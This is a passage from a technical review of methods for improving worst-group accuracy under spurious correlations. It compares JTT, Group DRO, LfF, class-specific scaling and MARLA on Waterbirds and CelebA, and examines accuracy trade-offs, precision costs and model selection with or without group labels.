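| Li and colleagues (2025) | Waterbirds 91.1% | Frozen after ERM | None |
| Ye and colleagues (2025) | Waterbirds 92.2%, CelebA 84.4% | Frozen after ERM | None, but half of the validation set serves as training data |
| Zhu and colleagues (2025) | Waterbirds 84.3%, CelebA 91.1% | Pretrained CLIP | None |
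| Kumar (2026) | Waterbirds 80.8% | Retrained with the classifier | None |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | Waterbirds 90.3% | ERM, then further training on inferred environments | Validation data |
| Group DRO, run by Jo and colleagues (2025) | Waterbirds 90.6%, CelebA 89.3% | Trained with Group DRO | All training data |
| Group DRO, run by Park and colleagues (2025) | Waterbirds 78.6% | Trained with Group DRO | All training data |

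## What does a better worst group cost in average and unbiased accuracy?

Raising worst-group accuracy usually lowers average accuracy, because the spurious attribute predicts the label on data that resemble the training set. In CelebA's training set, for example, women are about twelve times as likely as men to be blond, according to counts by Idrissi and colleagues. When hair color is hard to judge from a photograph, a classifier that uses gender makes fewer mistakes overall than one that ignores it.

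Bayes' theorem shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the hair in an image is $r$ times as common among blond people as among non-blond people, and that this holds for both genders. The odds that the person is blond are then

$$\text{women: } r \times \frac{22{,}880}{71{,}629} \approx 0.32\,r, \qquad \text{men: } r \times \frac{1{,}387}{66{,}874} \approx 0.021\,r.$$

To make the fewest mistakes, a classifier should predict "blond" whenever the odds of being blond exceed one, which requires $r > 3.1$ for a woman and $r > 48$ for a man. At $r = 10$, the probability of being blond is 76% for a woman but only 17% for a man. Predicting "not blond" for every man at this $r$ is correct about five times out of six, but it misclassifies all the blond ones. Using the same cutoff for both genders would correct those errors but cause a larger number of new ones.

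Putting more emphasis on rare groups does not always improve worst-group accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' final classifier, the setting $\tau$ controls how much extra margin the rare pseudo-groups get in training. As they raised $\tau$ from 0 to 2 on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, average accuracy fell steadily, while worst-group accuracy generally rose until about $\tau = 1$ and then fell. In their theory, $\tau = 1$ minimizes the classifier's error averaged equally over groups.

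### What each method pays

The next table shows how many points of average accuracy JTT and Group DRO lost, and how many points of worst-group accuracy they gained, relative to ERM in Liu and colleagues' evaluation.

| | JTT: average lost | JTT: worst group gained | Group DRO: average lost | Group DRO: worst group gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4.0 | 14.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| CelebA | 7.6 | 33.9 | 2.7 | 41.7 |
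| MultiNLI | 3.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 9.8 |
| CivilComments | 1.5 | 11.9 | 3.7 | 12.5 |
| Mean | 4.2 | 16.2 | 2.8 | 20.7 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy more than JTT and lost less average accuracy on every dataset except CivilComments, where JTT gained almost as much and lost less than half as much. The difference between the two methods is largest on CelebA. In a set of images with the same composition as the training set, JTT would make about 12,400 more mistakes than ERM but classify at least 470 more blond men correctly. Group DRO would make about 4,400 more mistakes than ERM and classify at least 578 more blond men correctly. The other label-free methods lost even more average accuracy than JTT. LfF lost 10.5 points and gained 30.0 on the worst group, while CVaR DRO lost 13.1 and gained 17.2.

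Methods that infer groups had losses in average accuracy closer to Group DRO's. In the CelebA comparison by Nam, Kim and colleagues, EIIL lost 3.7 points of average accuracy and gained 36.1 points of worst-group accuracy. Their own method, Spread Spurious Attribute, which learns the attribute from a few group labels, lost 2.8 and gained 42.6. JTT probably loses more average accuracy because most of the images it upweights show blond people, so the final classifier predicts "blond" too often for everyone.

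The loss in average accuracy also depends on tuning. Liu and colleagues chose all settings by worst-group accuracy alone, so a setting could win by a fraction of a point even if it lowered average accuracy by several points. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) avoids this problem on CivilComments by plotting each method's scores over a grid of settings. In one test with simple fixed text features, it reports a worst-group accuracy of 48.5% and a mean accuracy of 82.9% for its own method, compared with 42.5% and 85.6% for Group DRO. Another method could therefore give up more mean accuracy than Group DRO does in exchange for higher worst-group accuracy.

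### Unbiased accuracy can move the other way

Unbiased accuracy usually rises with worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues found a positive linear relationship between the two across the models in their benchmark. The two can still diverge for individual methods, because with four groups the worst one has only a quarter of the weight in the mean.

Seo and colleagues, who proposed weighting clusters by loss and size, tested several methods on 22 CelebA attributes with gender as the spurious attribute. Compared with their baseline, LfF raised one of the two accuracies and lowered the other on five of the 22 attributes.

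| Attribute to recognize | Unbiased: baseline | Unbiased: LfF | Worst group: baseline | Worst group: LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy make-up | 71.2% | 56.3% | 17.4% | 30.8% |
| Big lips | 60.9% | 46.7% | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Blurry image | 73.1% | 76.7% | 45.7% | 43.8% |
| Receding hairline | 69.7% | 70.6% | 35.7% | 32.1% |
| Necklace | 55.0% | 58.6% | 2.7% | 0.2% |

On heavy make-up, the worst group's accuracy rose by 13 points, but the mean of the other three groups fell from 89% to 65%. LfF did poorly overall in this comparison, lowering both accuracies on 14 attributes. The choice of measure also matters for stronger methods. Seo and colleagues' method and Group DRO rank in opposite orders on unbiased and worst-group accuracy for nine of the 22 attributes, although most of those differences are small. For earrings, their method had higher unbiased accuracy (84.6% against 83.5%), while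 Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy (75.2% against 72.8%).

*Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (Seo and Han, 2024) reports that group subsampling on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 76.3% to 86.5%, but lowered unbiased accuracy from 89.4% to 88.2% and average accuracy from 97.2% to 87.3%. Group reweighting, which uses the same labels but keeps all the images, reached 86.1% on the worst group, with an unbiased accuracy of 89.3% and an average of 95.1%. Most of the accuracy lost with subsampling therefore came from discarding 95% of the data.

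### A table that mixes the two measures

Kim and colleagues compare nine classifiers on CelebA hair colour by unbiased accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the gap between them. They use the gap to argue that LWBC, their committee method, treats groups more evenly than other methods. However, most of the figures in the "unbiased" column are average accuracies.

| Classifier | Printed as unbiased | Worst group | Printed gap | What the first figure is |
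|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.6% | 47.2% | 48.4 | Average, from Liu and colleagues |
| JTT | 88.0% | 81.1% | 6.9 | Average, from Liu and colleagues |
| EIIL | 91.9% | 83.3% | 8.6 | Average, as in Nam, Kim and colleagues |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 92.8% | 89.8% | 3.0 | Average, as in Nam, Kim and colleagues |
| Group DRO | 93.1% | 88.5% | 4.6 | Average, as in Nam, Kim and colleagues |
| CVaR DRO | 82.4% | 64.4% | 18.0 | Probably average |
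| LfF | 86.0% | 70.6% | 15.4 | Probably average |
| ERM on self-supervised features | 80.5% | 38.5% | 42.0 | Unbiased |
| LWBC | 88.9% | 85.5% | 3.4 | Unbiased |

Only the ERM figure is too high to be an unbiased accuracy. The other averages are possible values for unbiased accuracy, so readers can find the mistake only by checking the sources. The Group DRO and Spread Spurious Attribute figures match Nam, Kim and colleagues' column of averages, including the standard deviations.

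The figures for CVaR DRO and LfF do not quite match any of these sources. Liu and colleagues list average accuracies of 82.5% for CVaR DRO and 85.1% for LfF, and a worst-group accuracy of 77.2% for LfF. However, their paper exists in two versions with different results. JTT closes 85% of the gap to Group DRO according to the conference version's abstract, but 75% according to the revised version. Kim and colleagues may have copied the CVaR DRO and LfF rows from the conference version.

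Another table in the same paper confirms the mix-up, since it lists much lower unbiased accuracies for ERM (70.3%) and Group DRO (85.4%). The two tables give the same figures for LWBC and for ERM on self-supervised features, so those figures are unbiased accuracies.

With ERM's true unbiased accuracy of about 82.7%, its gap is about 35.5 points instead of 48.4. This reverses one comparison. In the printed table, self-supervised features appear to narrow ERM's gap from 48.4 points to 42.0, but the corrected gap is smaller without them. (The networks also differ, so self-supervision may not be the cause.)

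LWBC's gap of 3.4 points is correct and still small compared with ERM's, but its apparent advantage over Group DRO's 4.6 points disappears. Seo and Han measured 92.0% unbiased and 88.4% worst-group accuracy for Group DRO on CelebA, a gap of 3.6 points, and Seo and colleagues' results give a gap of 3.5.

Neither table gives LWBC's average accuracy, but the other scores bound it. LWBC's mean accuracy is 90.6% on the two bias-aligned groups and 87.2% on the two bias-conflicting ones, and no group's accuracy is below 85.5%. If the groups are weighted by their sizes in the training set, the average lies between 87.0% and 91.2%. That is roughly 4 to 9 points below the usual ERM average of about 95.6%, a larger drop than Group DRO's and possibly as large as JTT's.

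### Changing the trade-off after training

A method's price is hard to judge from one pair of scores because even an ordinary classifier can trade average accuracy for worst-group accuracy. Seo and Han do this by class-specific scaling, which multiplies each class's score by a constant before choosing the highest. With scores $\hat y_c$ and constants $s_c$, the prediction is

$$\arg\max_c \; s_c\, \hat y_c.$$

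With two classes, this only moves the decision threshold. If the "blond" score counts five times as much as the other, the classifier predicts "blond" when the probability of blond exceeds 1/6 instead of 1/2.

The procedure needs a trained classifier and a validation set with group labels:

1. Choose the accuracy to maximize: average, unbiased or worst-group.
2. For one class, try 401 constants, $1.05^n$ for every whole number $n$ from −200 to 200, and keep the one with the best validation result.
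3. Do the same for each remaining class, keeping the constants already chosen.
4. Apply the constants to the test data.

Scaling does not change the network, so the search for constants takes seconds. On CelebA, scaling raised the worst-group accuracy of an ERM-trained ResNet-18 from 34.5% to 82.8%. Seo and Han's main table also lists an unbiased accuracy of 91.2% and an average accuracy of 95.8% for scaled ERM, but they chose the constants separately for each measure, so no single classifier has all three scores. Their appendix gives the scores that a single classifier achieves together.

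| CelebA, ResNet-18 | Worst group | Unbiased | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5% | 77.7% | 95.5% |
| ERM, scaled for average accuracy | 45.0% | 81.7% | 95.8% |
| ERM, scaled for the worst group | 82.1% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Class reweighting | 70.6% | 88.7% | 94.2% |
| LfF | 55.6% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| JTT | 75.1% | 85.9% | 89.8% |
| Group DRO | 88.4% | 92.0% | 93.2% |

Scaling raised worst-group accuracy by 47.6 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.3 points. The scaled ERM classifier beat JTT on worst-group, average and unbiased accuracy. Its worst-group and average accuracies are also higher than the 81.1% and 88.0% that Liu and colleagues reported for JTT with a larger network. Its worst-group accuracy is 3.4 points lower than LWBC's, but its unbiased accuracy is 2.2 points higher and its average accuracy is at least one point higher. The standard deviation of its worst-group accuracy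 is 3.7 points, so it is not clear that LWBC is better even on that measure. Group DRO still scores higher than the scaled classifier on all three measures.

Scaling works so well on CelebA because ERM does far worse on blond men than on non-blond women. A lower threshold for "blond" therefore helps blond men a lot before accuracy on non-blond women falls too far. On Waterbirds, the two weak groups belong to different classes and have almost the same accuracy, so any scaling constant that helps one hurts the other. Scaling raised ERM's worst-group accuracy there by only 5.3 points, to 81.6%, compared with 88.0% for Group DRO.

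The gain was 11.0 points on CivilComments, where toxic comments are rare. It was only 1.2 points on FMoW, a satellite image dataset with more than 60 classes and test images from later years than the training images. Group DRO did slightly worse than unscaled ERM there (33.7% against 34.5%).

The method needs group labels on the validation set, as do the tuned versions of JTT and LfF. With 10% of CelebA's validation set, scaling still reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group. With 1%, about 200 images, it reached 79.2%, but the standard deviation was 10.3 points. A sample that small contains only about two blond men, so the choice of constant depends heavily on chance.

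Adjustments after training can also change which classifier looks best. Wang and colleagues point out that the saved network with the highest worst-group accuracy before its last layer is refitted may not be the best one afterwards. In fairness research, *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) has an aim similar to Seo and Han's, which is to build a classifier whose balance between accuracy and fairness users can change without retraining.

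### Moving along a curve or raising it

Each choice of constants gives one pair of average and worst-group accuracy, and together the best pairs form a trade-off curve. Seo and Han summarize the whole curve with robust coverage, the area under it:

$$\text{coverage} = \int_0^1 \max_{s}\,\{\text{worst-group accuracy}(s) : \text{average accuracy}(s) \ge c\}\; dc.$$

For each required level $c$ of average accuracy, the formula takes the best worst-group accuracy that any scaling $s$ can reach. Suppose a classifier has only two settings, one with 92% average and 82% worst-group accuracy, and the other with 96% average and 45% worst-group accuracy. The best worst-group accuracy is 82% for any requirement up to 92%, 45% from there to 96%, and zero above that. Averaged over $c$, this gives a coverage of $0.92 \times 82 + 0.04 \times 45$, or about 77%. Replacing worst-group with unbiased accuracy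 in the formula gives unbiased coverage.

| Coverage with class-specific scaling | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, unbiased | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.0 | 88.1 | 76.1 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 | 88.2 | 73.6 |
| LfF | 74.1 | 79.7 | – |
| JTT | 77.3 | 81.9 | – |
| Group subsampling | 83.6 | 87.5 | 80.6 |
| Group reweighting | 86.9 | 88.4 | 83.7 |
| Group DRO | 87.3 | 88.3 | 83.4 |

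On CelebA, class reweighting has practically the same coverage as ERM. It improves worst-group accuracy by moving to another point on ERM's curve, which scaling can reach without retraining. JTT also has a much better worst-group accuracy than unscaled ERM, but its curve is lower, so scaling ERM could give the same worst-group accuracy with a higher average. Group DRO raises the curve by 4.3 points on CelebA and 7.3 on Waterbirds, so group labels provide an improvement that scaling cannot. However, they add only 0.2 points of unbiased coverage on CelebA.

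JTT may be better than these results suggest. Seo and Han write that they updated its error set every epoch on CelebA, and frequent updates lowered JTT's accuracy in Liu and colleagues' Waterbirds test. If Seo and Han's description is accurate, they tested a weaker variant of JTT. They did not measure LWBC's coverage, so it is unknown whether a committee raises the curve.

The coverages are also somewhat optimistic. The area cannot exceed the highest worst-group accuracy multiplied by the highest average accuracy. For ERM on CelebA, that limit is 82.8% × 95.8%, or 79.3%, when the constants are chosen on validation data, but the reported coverage is 83.0. The reported coverage therefore seems to use the constants that work best on the test images, which nobody would know in advance. In a separate set of runs, the "realized" coverage is about three points lower for both ERM (75.9 instead of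 78.9) and Group DRO (81.0 instead of 84.2). Group DRO leads by about five points on either measure.

A single constant per class cannot undo the influence of gender, because men and women need different constants. In the calculation with Bayes' theorem, correcting for gender requires multiplying the "blond" score by about 48 for men and 3.1 for women. Seo and Han trained a second model to predict the spurious attribute and chose separate constants for each predicted value. This raised ERM's worst-group coverage on CelebA to 87.6, about the same as Group DRO's. With gender labels for only 0.1% of the training images, about 160, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.4% and an average of 92.4%, although it still used the group-labelled validation set to choose the constants.

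Another variant uses clusters in place of predicted attributes. It divides the validation images into 20 clusters by their features, finds constants for each, and gives every test image the constants of its nearest cluster. This raised ERM's coverage on Waterbirds from 76.1 to 83.4, equal to Group DRO's, but on CelebA only from 83.0 to 83.4. The clusters probably separate land from water backgrounds better than they separate men from women. When Seo and Han chose the constants for worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, this variant reached 89.3%, with an average accuracy of 94.1%, compared with 88.0% and 95.8% for Group DRO.

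None of these adjustments changes the network's features. Seo and Han suggest that much debiasing during training may also mostly adjust predictions instead of teaching the network less biased features. Class reweighting fits this suggestion well, but Group DRO fits it less well because its curve is higher than the one ERM reaches with the same kind of scaling.

### The cost in precision

Precision, unlike worst-group accuracy, shows how far one can trust a classifier's answers. For the class "blond", it is the share of people classified as blond who really are. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have lower worst-case precision, with a strong negative linear relationship on the datasets they plotted. They consider this alarming for applications such as medical diagnosis.

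The CelebA results of Liu and colleagues show how large the effect can be. In a set with the same composition as the training data, their ERM classifier would label 25,019 people blond, of whom 21,041 are, a precision of 84%. For JTT and Group DRO, the average and worst-group accuracies limit the possible precision to a narrow range. JTT's average accuracy of 88.0% means about 19,500 mistakes. It classifies at least 81.1% of each group correctly, so at most about 4,600 of these mistakes can be blond people it missed. At least 14,900 must be non-blond people it labelled blond, compared with about 4,000 for ERM.

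JTT's precision is therefore only 55% to 57%, so more than 40% of the people it labels blond are not blond. The same calculation gives 68% to 71% for Group DRO and 66% to 70% for Seo and Han's ERM classifier scaled for the worst group. In disease detection, the better worst-group accuracy would come with many more false positives, and JTT would produce the most.

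## Are group labels still needed to choose the settings?

JTT, LfF and LWBC train without group labels, but their results depend on their settings. JTT, for example, needs a stopping time for its first network and an upweighting factor, as well as the usual learning rate and $\ell_2$ penalty. Most studies try many combinations and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so the validation set must have group labels.

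Average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing settings because the rare groups hardly affect it. Emphasizing the error set usually lowers average accuracy, so tuning for it tends to favour settings that act like ERM. Liu and colleagues found that such tuning typically selected weaker $\ell_2$ penalties and longer training, and reweighting has little effect in those conditions.

### What tuning without group labels costs

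Liu and colleagues tuned three label-free methods both ways.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When settings were chosen without group labels, JTT lost 24 points of accuracy on Waterbirds and half of its accuracy on CelebA, and LfF lost even more. Both methods, and a third in the same study, scored below ERM, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. The comparison is unfair to them, though, because Liu and colleagues had tuned ERM with group labels.

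Idrissi and colleagues provide the missing baseline. They selected every method's settings and stopping epoch by average validation accuracy, then measured how far worst-group accuracy fell, averaged over four datasets. The last column shows the original score minus that drop.

| Method | Group labels in training | Tuned with group labels | Drop | Tuned without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
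| ERM | No | 73.5% | 15.6 | 57.9% |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 19.7 | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2% | 13.1 | 63.1% |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6% | 24.4 | 45.2% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4% | 17.2 | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8% | 10.4 | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 14.9 | 65.6% |

JTT leads ERM by 0.6 points when the validation set has group labels but trails it by 3.5 when it doesn't. Labelling the validation set improves ERM by 15.6 points, about twice the gain from switching from ERM to Group DRO, with or without validation labels. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most for selecting models. Group DRO's score without validation labels describes an unlikely situation, since someone with a fully labelled training set could hold some of it back for validation. Group subsampling lost the least without validation labels, probably because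 its accuracy stays fairly stable in long training runs, so a badly chosen epoch does less harm.

Published comparisons can make this use of labels hard to see. Ye and colleagues list LfF's 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA among results that use no group labels in training or validation. These match the scores that Liu and colleagues got by tuning with group labels, and *SAGE* (2026) correctly lists them under methods with labelled validation data. The correct figures for a comparison without group labels are 44.1% and 24.4%.

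LWBC also depended on such information. For CelebA, Kim and colleagues chose its settings and stopping time by accuracy on a validation set that contained only bias-conflicting images. Building such a set requires knowing each person's gender as well as hair colour. Their search space had 17,640 combinations of six settings, which gave the validation set a lot of influence. They followed earlier studies in using this set, so the comparison with those studies may be fair, but LWBC's 85.5% still relied on group labels. For NICO and ImageNet-9, they tuned on ordinary validation accuracy, and the committee added less than a point on the datasets' own test images.

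### How few labels are enough?

Liu and colleagues also tuned JTT on smaller parts of the labelled validation sets.

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds images | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA images | CelebA worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,199 | 86.7% | 19,867 | 81.1% |
| 1/5 | about 240 | 84.0% | about 3,970 | 81.1% |
| 1/10 | 119 | 86.9% | about 1,990 | 81.1% |
| 1/20 | about 60 | 76.0% | 993 | 82.2% |

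According to the caption of their table, the drop at 1/20 is on CelebA, but in the table itself it is on Waterbirds. The text matches the table, since it reports good results with 119 Waterbirds images and 993 CelebA images.

These small validation sets contain very few examples of the worst group. A random 5% of CelebA's validation set has about nine blond men, so misclassifying one more man lowers the group's measured accuracy by about 11 points. The same fraction of the Waterbirds set has about seven waterbirds on land. These few examples were apparently enough to choose good settings on CelebA but not on Waterbirds, although a different random draw of so few images could easily have given the opposite result.

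### Selecting by worst-class accuracy

A simple replacement is worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the classifier does worst. It needs only class labels, and Yang and colleagues call it "surprisingly effective". How well it tracks worst-group accuracy depends on the worst group's share of its class in the validation set.

Only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in CelebA's validation set are men. If accuracy on blond men rose by 34 points, as it did with JTT, and nothing else changed, accuracy on the blond class would rise by 2 points. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land and 133 on water, so the same improvement on waterbirds on land would raise accuracy on all waterbirds by 17 points. If the validation set had the training set's proportions, the rise would be 1.7 points. Good results with worst-class selection on Waterbirds therefore depend partly on group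 information built into the validation set.

In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) selected settings for a wide range of methods by worst-class accuracy. With settings chosen this way, JTT reached 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA. Both are eight or nine points above what Liu and colleagues got by tuning for average accuracy, but far below the 86.7% and 81.1% they got by tuning with group labels. The implementations differ, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

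Gourabathina and colleagues provide cleaner evidence because they ran some methods with both kinds of selection. When they chose settings by worst-class instead of worst-group accuracy, retraining the last layer on balanced classes lost less than one point on each of the four standard datasets. CVaR DRO lost nothing on Waterbirds and 2 points on CelebA, but 15 on MultiNLI, where only 3% of the neutral pairs in the validation set contain a negation word. Worst-class selection seems to work well for methods that are not very sensitive to their settings, but less reliably for those that are.

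Ye and colleagues also chose settings by worst-class accuracy, and reached 92.2% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. Gourabathina and colleagues reran that method without group labels and got only 78.9% and 65.7%. If the rerun used held-out training images instead of validation images, it would have lost the even split of backgrounds on Waterbirds, but this would not explain the drop on CelebA.

### Using a biased classifier to form validation groups

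Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, replace the missing group labels with the predictions of a biased classifier. They pretrain a network on the images without class labels, freeze it, and train a linear classifier on its features. They then sort the validation examples by true label $y$ and biased prediction $b$. With $K$ classes, this gives $K^2$ sets $S_{y,b}$, and the score of a candidate model $f$ is

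$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\,b} \frac{1}{|S_{y,b}|}\sum_{i \in S_{y,b}} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

For Waterbirds, one of the four sets contains the waterbirds that the biased classifier misclassifies as landbirds. These should mostly be waterbirds on land. This set makes up a quarter of the score's weight, however small it is. For tasks with few classes, Tsirigotis and colleagues prefer the lowest of the set accuracies to the mean.

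Their training method, uLA, uses the same biased predictions. During training, it adds $\eta \log \hat p(y \mid b)$ to each class's score, where $\hat p(y \mid b)$ is the fraction of training examples with prediction $b$ that have label $y$. It drops this adjustment at test time, as Zhu and colleagues do with theirs.

Without group labels for training or validation, uLA reached 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. Its Waterbirds score is close to what JTT reached with labelled validation data, and its CelebA score is about five points higher than JTT's, though with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. CelebA is the better test because its validation set has nearly the same group proportions as its training set.

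To check the validation score, Tsirigotis and colleagues trained models with many settings on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% bias-conflicting images. The score's correlation with unbiased test accuracy was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.89). When they trained the biased classifier in the ordinary supervised way, the correlation was 0.69 (0.59 to 0.77). They explain that a supervised network can fit the training set completely, after which the score behaves like ordinary validation accuracy. The intervals overlap slightly, so the advantage over supervised training is likely but not certain. Even a correlation of 0.82 leaves about a third of the variation in test accuracy unexplained.

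No selection rule can measure performance on a group missing from the validation set. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this case with photographs of coloured objects on a robot arm, where each shape appeared in only some of the colours during training and validation. With two colours per shape, a third of the test images showed familiar combinations. ERM, JTT and Group DRO all scored between 31% and 32%, while uLA reached 59.6%. They attribute the gain to uLA's pretraining, because the biased classifier recovered the colours poorly here.

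### Judging the inferred groups directly

Tuning methods that infer groups takes a lot of computation, because testing each setting of the first stage normally requires training a final classifier. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, propose evaluating the inferred groups directly, which they report reduces the computation needed for selection by a factor of about 100. In their benchmark of more than 5,000 models, a poor setting from a carefully chosen range could lower worst-group accuracy by over 70%.

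This saves computation, but probably not labels, since checking the inferred groups requires some true group labels. The most accurate groups are also not always the most useful. When Liu and colleagues removed the bias-aligned waterbirds from JTT's error set, the share of bias-conflicting examples rose, but worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Judging groups directly makes more sense for methods that pass the inferred groups to Group DRO, which can weight each group separately.

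### No, partial and full knowledge of the groups

One can also reduce the number of choices that need validation labels. Kumar's fragility test, for example, has no stopping epoch to choose and uses no group labels at any stage. Gourabathina and colleagues keep the ERM classifier and allow only a small correction to it. Their method is now called MARLA, but Gourabathina (2026), an earlier version of the same work, called it Low-rank Error Informed Adaptation, or LEIA. It works as follows:

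1. Train a network by ERM on 80% of the training set and hold back the rest.
2. Give each held-back example a weight proportional to $\exp(\gamma(1 - p_i))$, where $p_i$ is the probability the network assigns to its correct label.
3. Find the $k$ directions in which the weighted features vary most. These form the columns of a matrix $V_k$.
4. Learn a correction to the class scores that uses only those directions:

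$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + A^\top V_k^\top z(x).$$

Here $z(x)$ are the features, and the method trains only $A$, which has one number per direction and class. Ten directions and two classes give 20 numbers, compared with 4,096 weights in the last layer of a ResNet-50. No example can count more than $e^\gamma$ times as much as another. The range of $k$ to search comes from how the variation is distributed over directions, which requires no group labels. When Gourabathina and colleagues let the whole last layer change instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on a set of chest X-rays.

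They compared three levels of knowledge about the groups. With no knowledge, they selected settings by worst-class accuracy. With partial knowledge, they knew one attribute, such as age, and selected by worst-group accuracy over the groups it defines, but tested on all groups. With full knowledge, they selected by worst-group accuracy over every group in the test. The table shows worst-group accuracy on GRACE, a registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome. AFR retrains the last layer, giving more weight to examples with a high loss.

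| Method | No knowledge | Age only | Sex only | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.3% | 91.1% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| LfF | 91.3% | 39.7% | 45.1% | 87.5% |
| JTT | 67.2% | 86.4% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| AFR | 52.7% | 84.0% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| MARLA | 94.2% | 92.6% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Knowing one attribute recovered most of the performance that JTT and AFR lost without group labels. Both still performed worse than ERM on this dataset, however much group information was available.

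Selection is unlikely to explain LfF's results. Its average accuracy was about 70% with partial knowledge and 94% with none. The model selected with no knowledge would almost certainly have had better worst-group accuracy on the age groups too, so selecting by age should have yielded that model instead of the 70% one. The training runs probably differed in some other way.

MARLA needed group labels the least. Choosing its settings with full knowledge of the group labels raised its worst-group accuracy by an average of only 0.8 points across seven datasets. The largest gain was 2.2 points, on CelebA. MARLA still relies on the original network having learned the right features and on its errors being concentrated in a few directions.

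Partial knowledge of the groups is also risky for methods that train on group labels. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that there is always some group whose omission makes Group DRO either pointless, because ERM is already optimal for the remaining groups, or potentially harmful, because some Group DRO solution has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group.

### What a small budget of labels buys

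Joshi and colleagues tuned all methods with group-labelled validation data, so readers can compare different uses of the labels within one study. Their two new datasets are SpuCoAnimals, with birds and dogs on typical backgrounds, and SpuCoSun, with scenes containing typical objects. SPARE is another method that infers groups, and PDE is another that needs group labels on the training set.

| Use of group labels | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun | Mean |
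|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning only | ERM | 80.1% | 78.7% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 29.3% | 56.8% |
| Tuning only | JTT | 83.1% | 81.5% | 68.3% | 57.4% | 55.8% | 69.2% |
| Tuning only | EIIL | 83.5% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 64.9% | 65.9% | 74.4% |
| Tuning only | SPARE | 91.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% | 76.5% |
| Tuning, and learning from validation data | Spread Spurious Attribute | 85.1% | 89.4% | 78.7% | 64.4% | 68.7% | 77.3% |
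| Tuning, and learning from validation data | Last-layer retraining | 90.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% | 79.1% |
| Tuning, and the whole training set | Group DRO | 85.7% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 77.3% |
| Tuning, and the whole training set | Group balancing | 88.1% | 88.6% | 82.7% | 69.9% | 69.9% | 79.8% |
| Tuning, and the whole training set | PDE | 90.3% | 91.0% | 84.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% | 80.7% |

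Someone who has labelled a validation set to tune JTT can use the same labels to retrain the last layer, which scored ten points higher than JTT on average. Labelling the training set too requires 4 to 20 times as many additional labels, and the best method that uses them gained only 1.6 points more. The validation sets of SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun have equal numbers of examples in every group, so retraining may have a smaller advantage with a randomly sampled validation set.

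When very few group labels are available, using them for tuning may work better than training on them. With 119 labelled Waterbirds images, Liu and colleagues tuned JTT to 86.9%. Ye and colleagues split the validation set in half and retrained the last layer on varying amounts of one half. They got 83.0% with about 120 images, 89.7% with 240 and 92.2% with 600, although they also used the other half for tuning. On CelebA, tuning JTT with about 1,000 labels gave 82.2%. Spread Spurious Attribute used the same number to learn the attribute instead, and came close to the result with a fully labelled training set.

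*For Robust Worst-Group Accuracy, Ignore Group Annotations* shows in theory and experiments that noisy group labels reduce the benefit of retraining the last layer on reweighted or subsampled groups. Its own last-layer method uses no group labels and is competitive with other recent methods that don't use them.

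## When do these methods stress the wrong examples?

An auxiliary model can misclassify a training example for reasons other than the spurious attribute, such as a wrong label or reliance on a different attribute. Upweighting its mistakes then emphasizes the wrong examples. If a group is missing from the training set, it has no examples to upweight.

Group labels solve only some of these problems. Label noise and missing groups also harm Group DRO, as do spurious attributes that the group labels leave out. Spurious attributes that a network learns late are mainly a problem for methods that infer groups from mistakes.

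### Mislabelled examples

Suppose a training set has 10,000 images in two equal classes, 1% of the images are bias-conflicting, and 2% of all labels are wrong at random. Suppose also that the auxiliary model always predicts the class associated with the spurious attribute. The last column uses the upweighting factor of 100 that Liu and colleagues chose for JTT on Waterbirds.

| Images | Number | In the error set | Total weight |
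|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-aligned, correct label | 9,702 | 0 | 9,702 |
| Bias-aligned, wrong label | 198 | 198 | 19,800 |
| Bias-conflicting, correct label | 98 | 98 | 9,800 |
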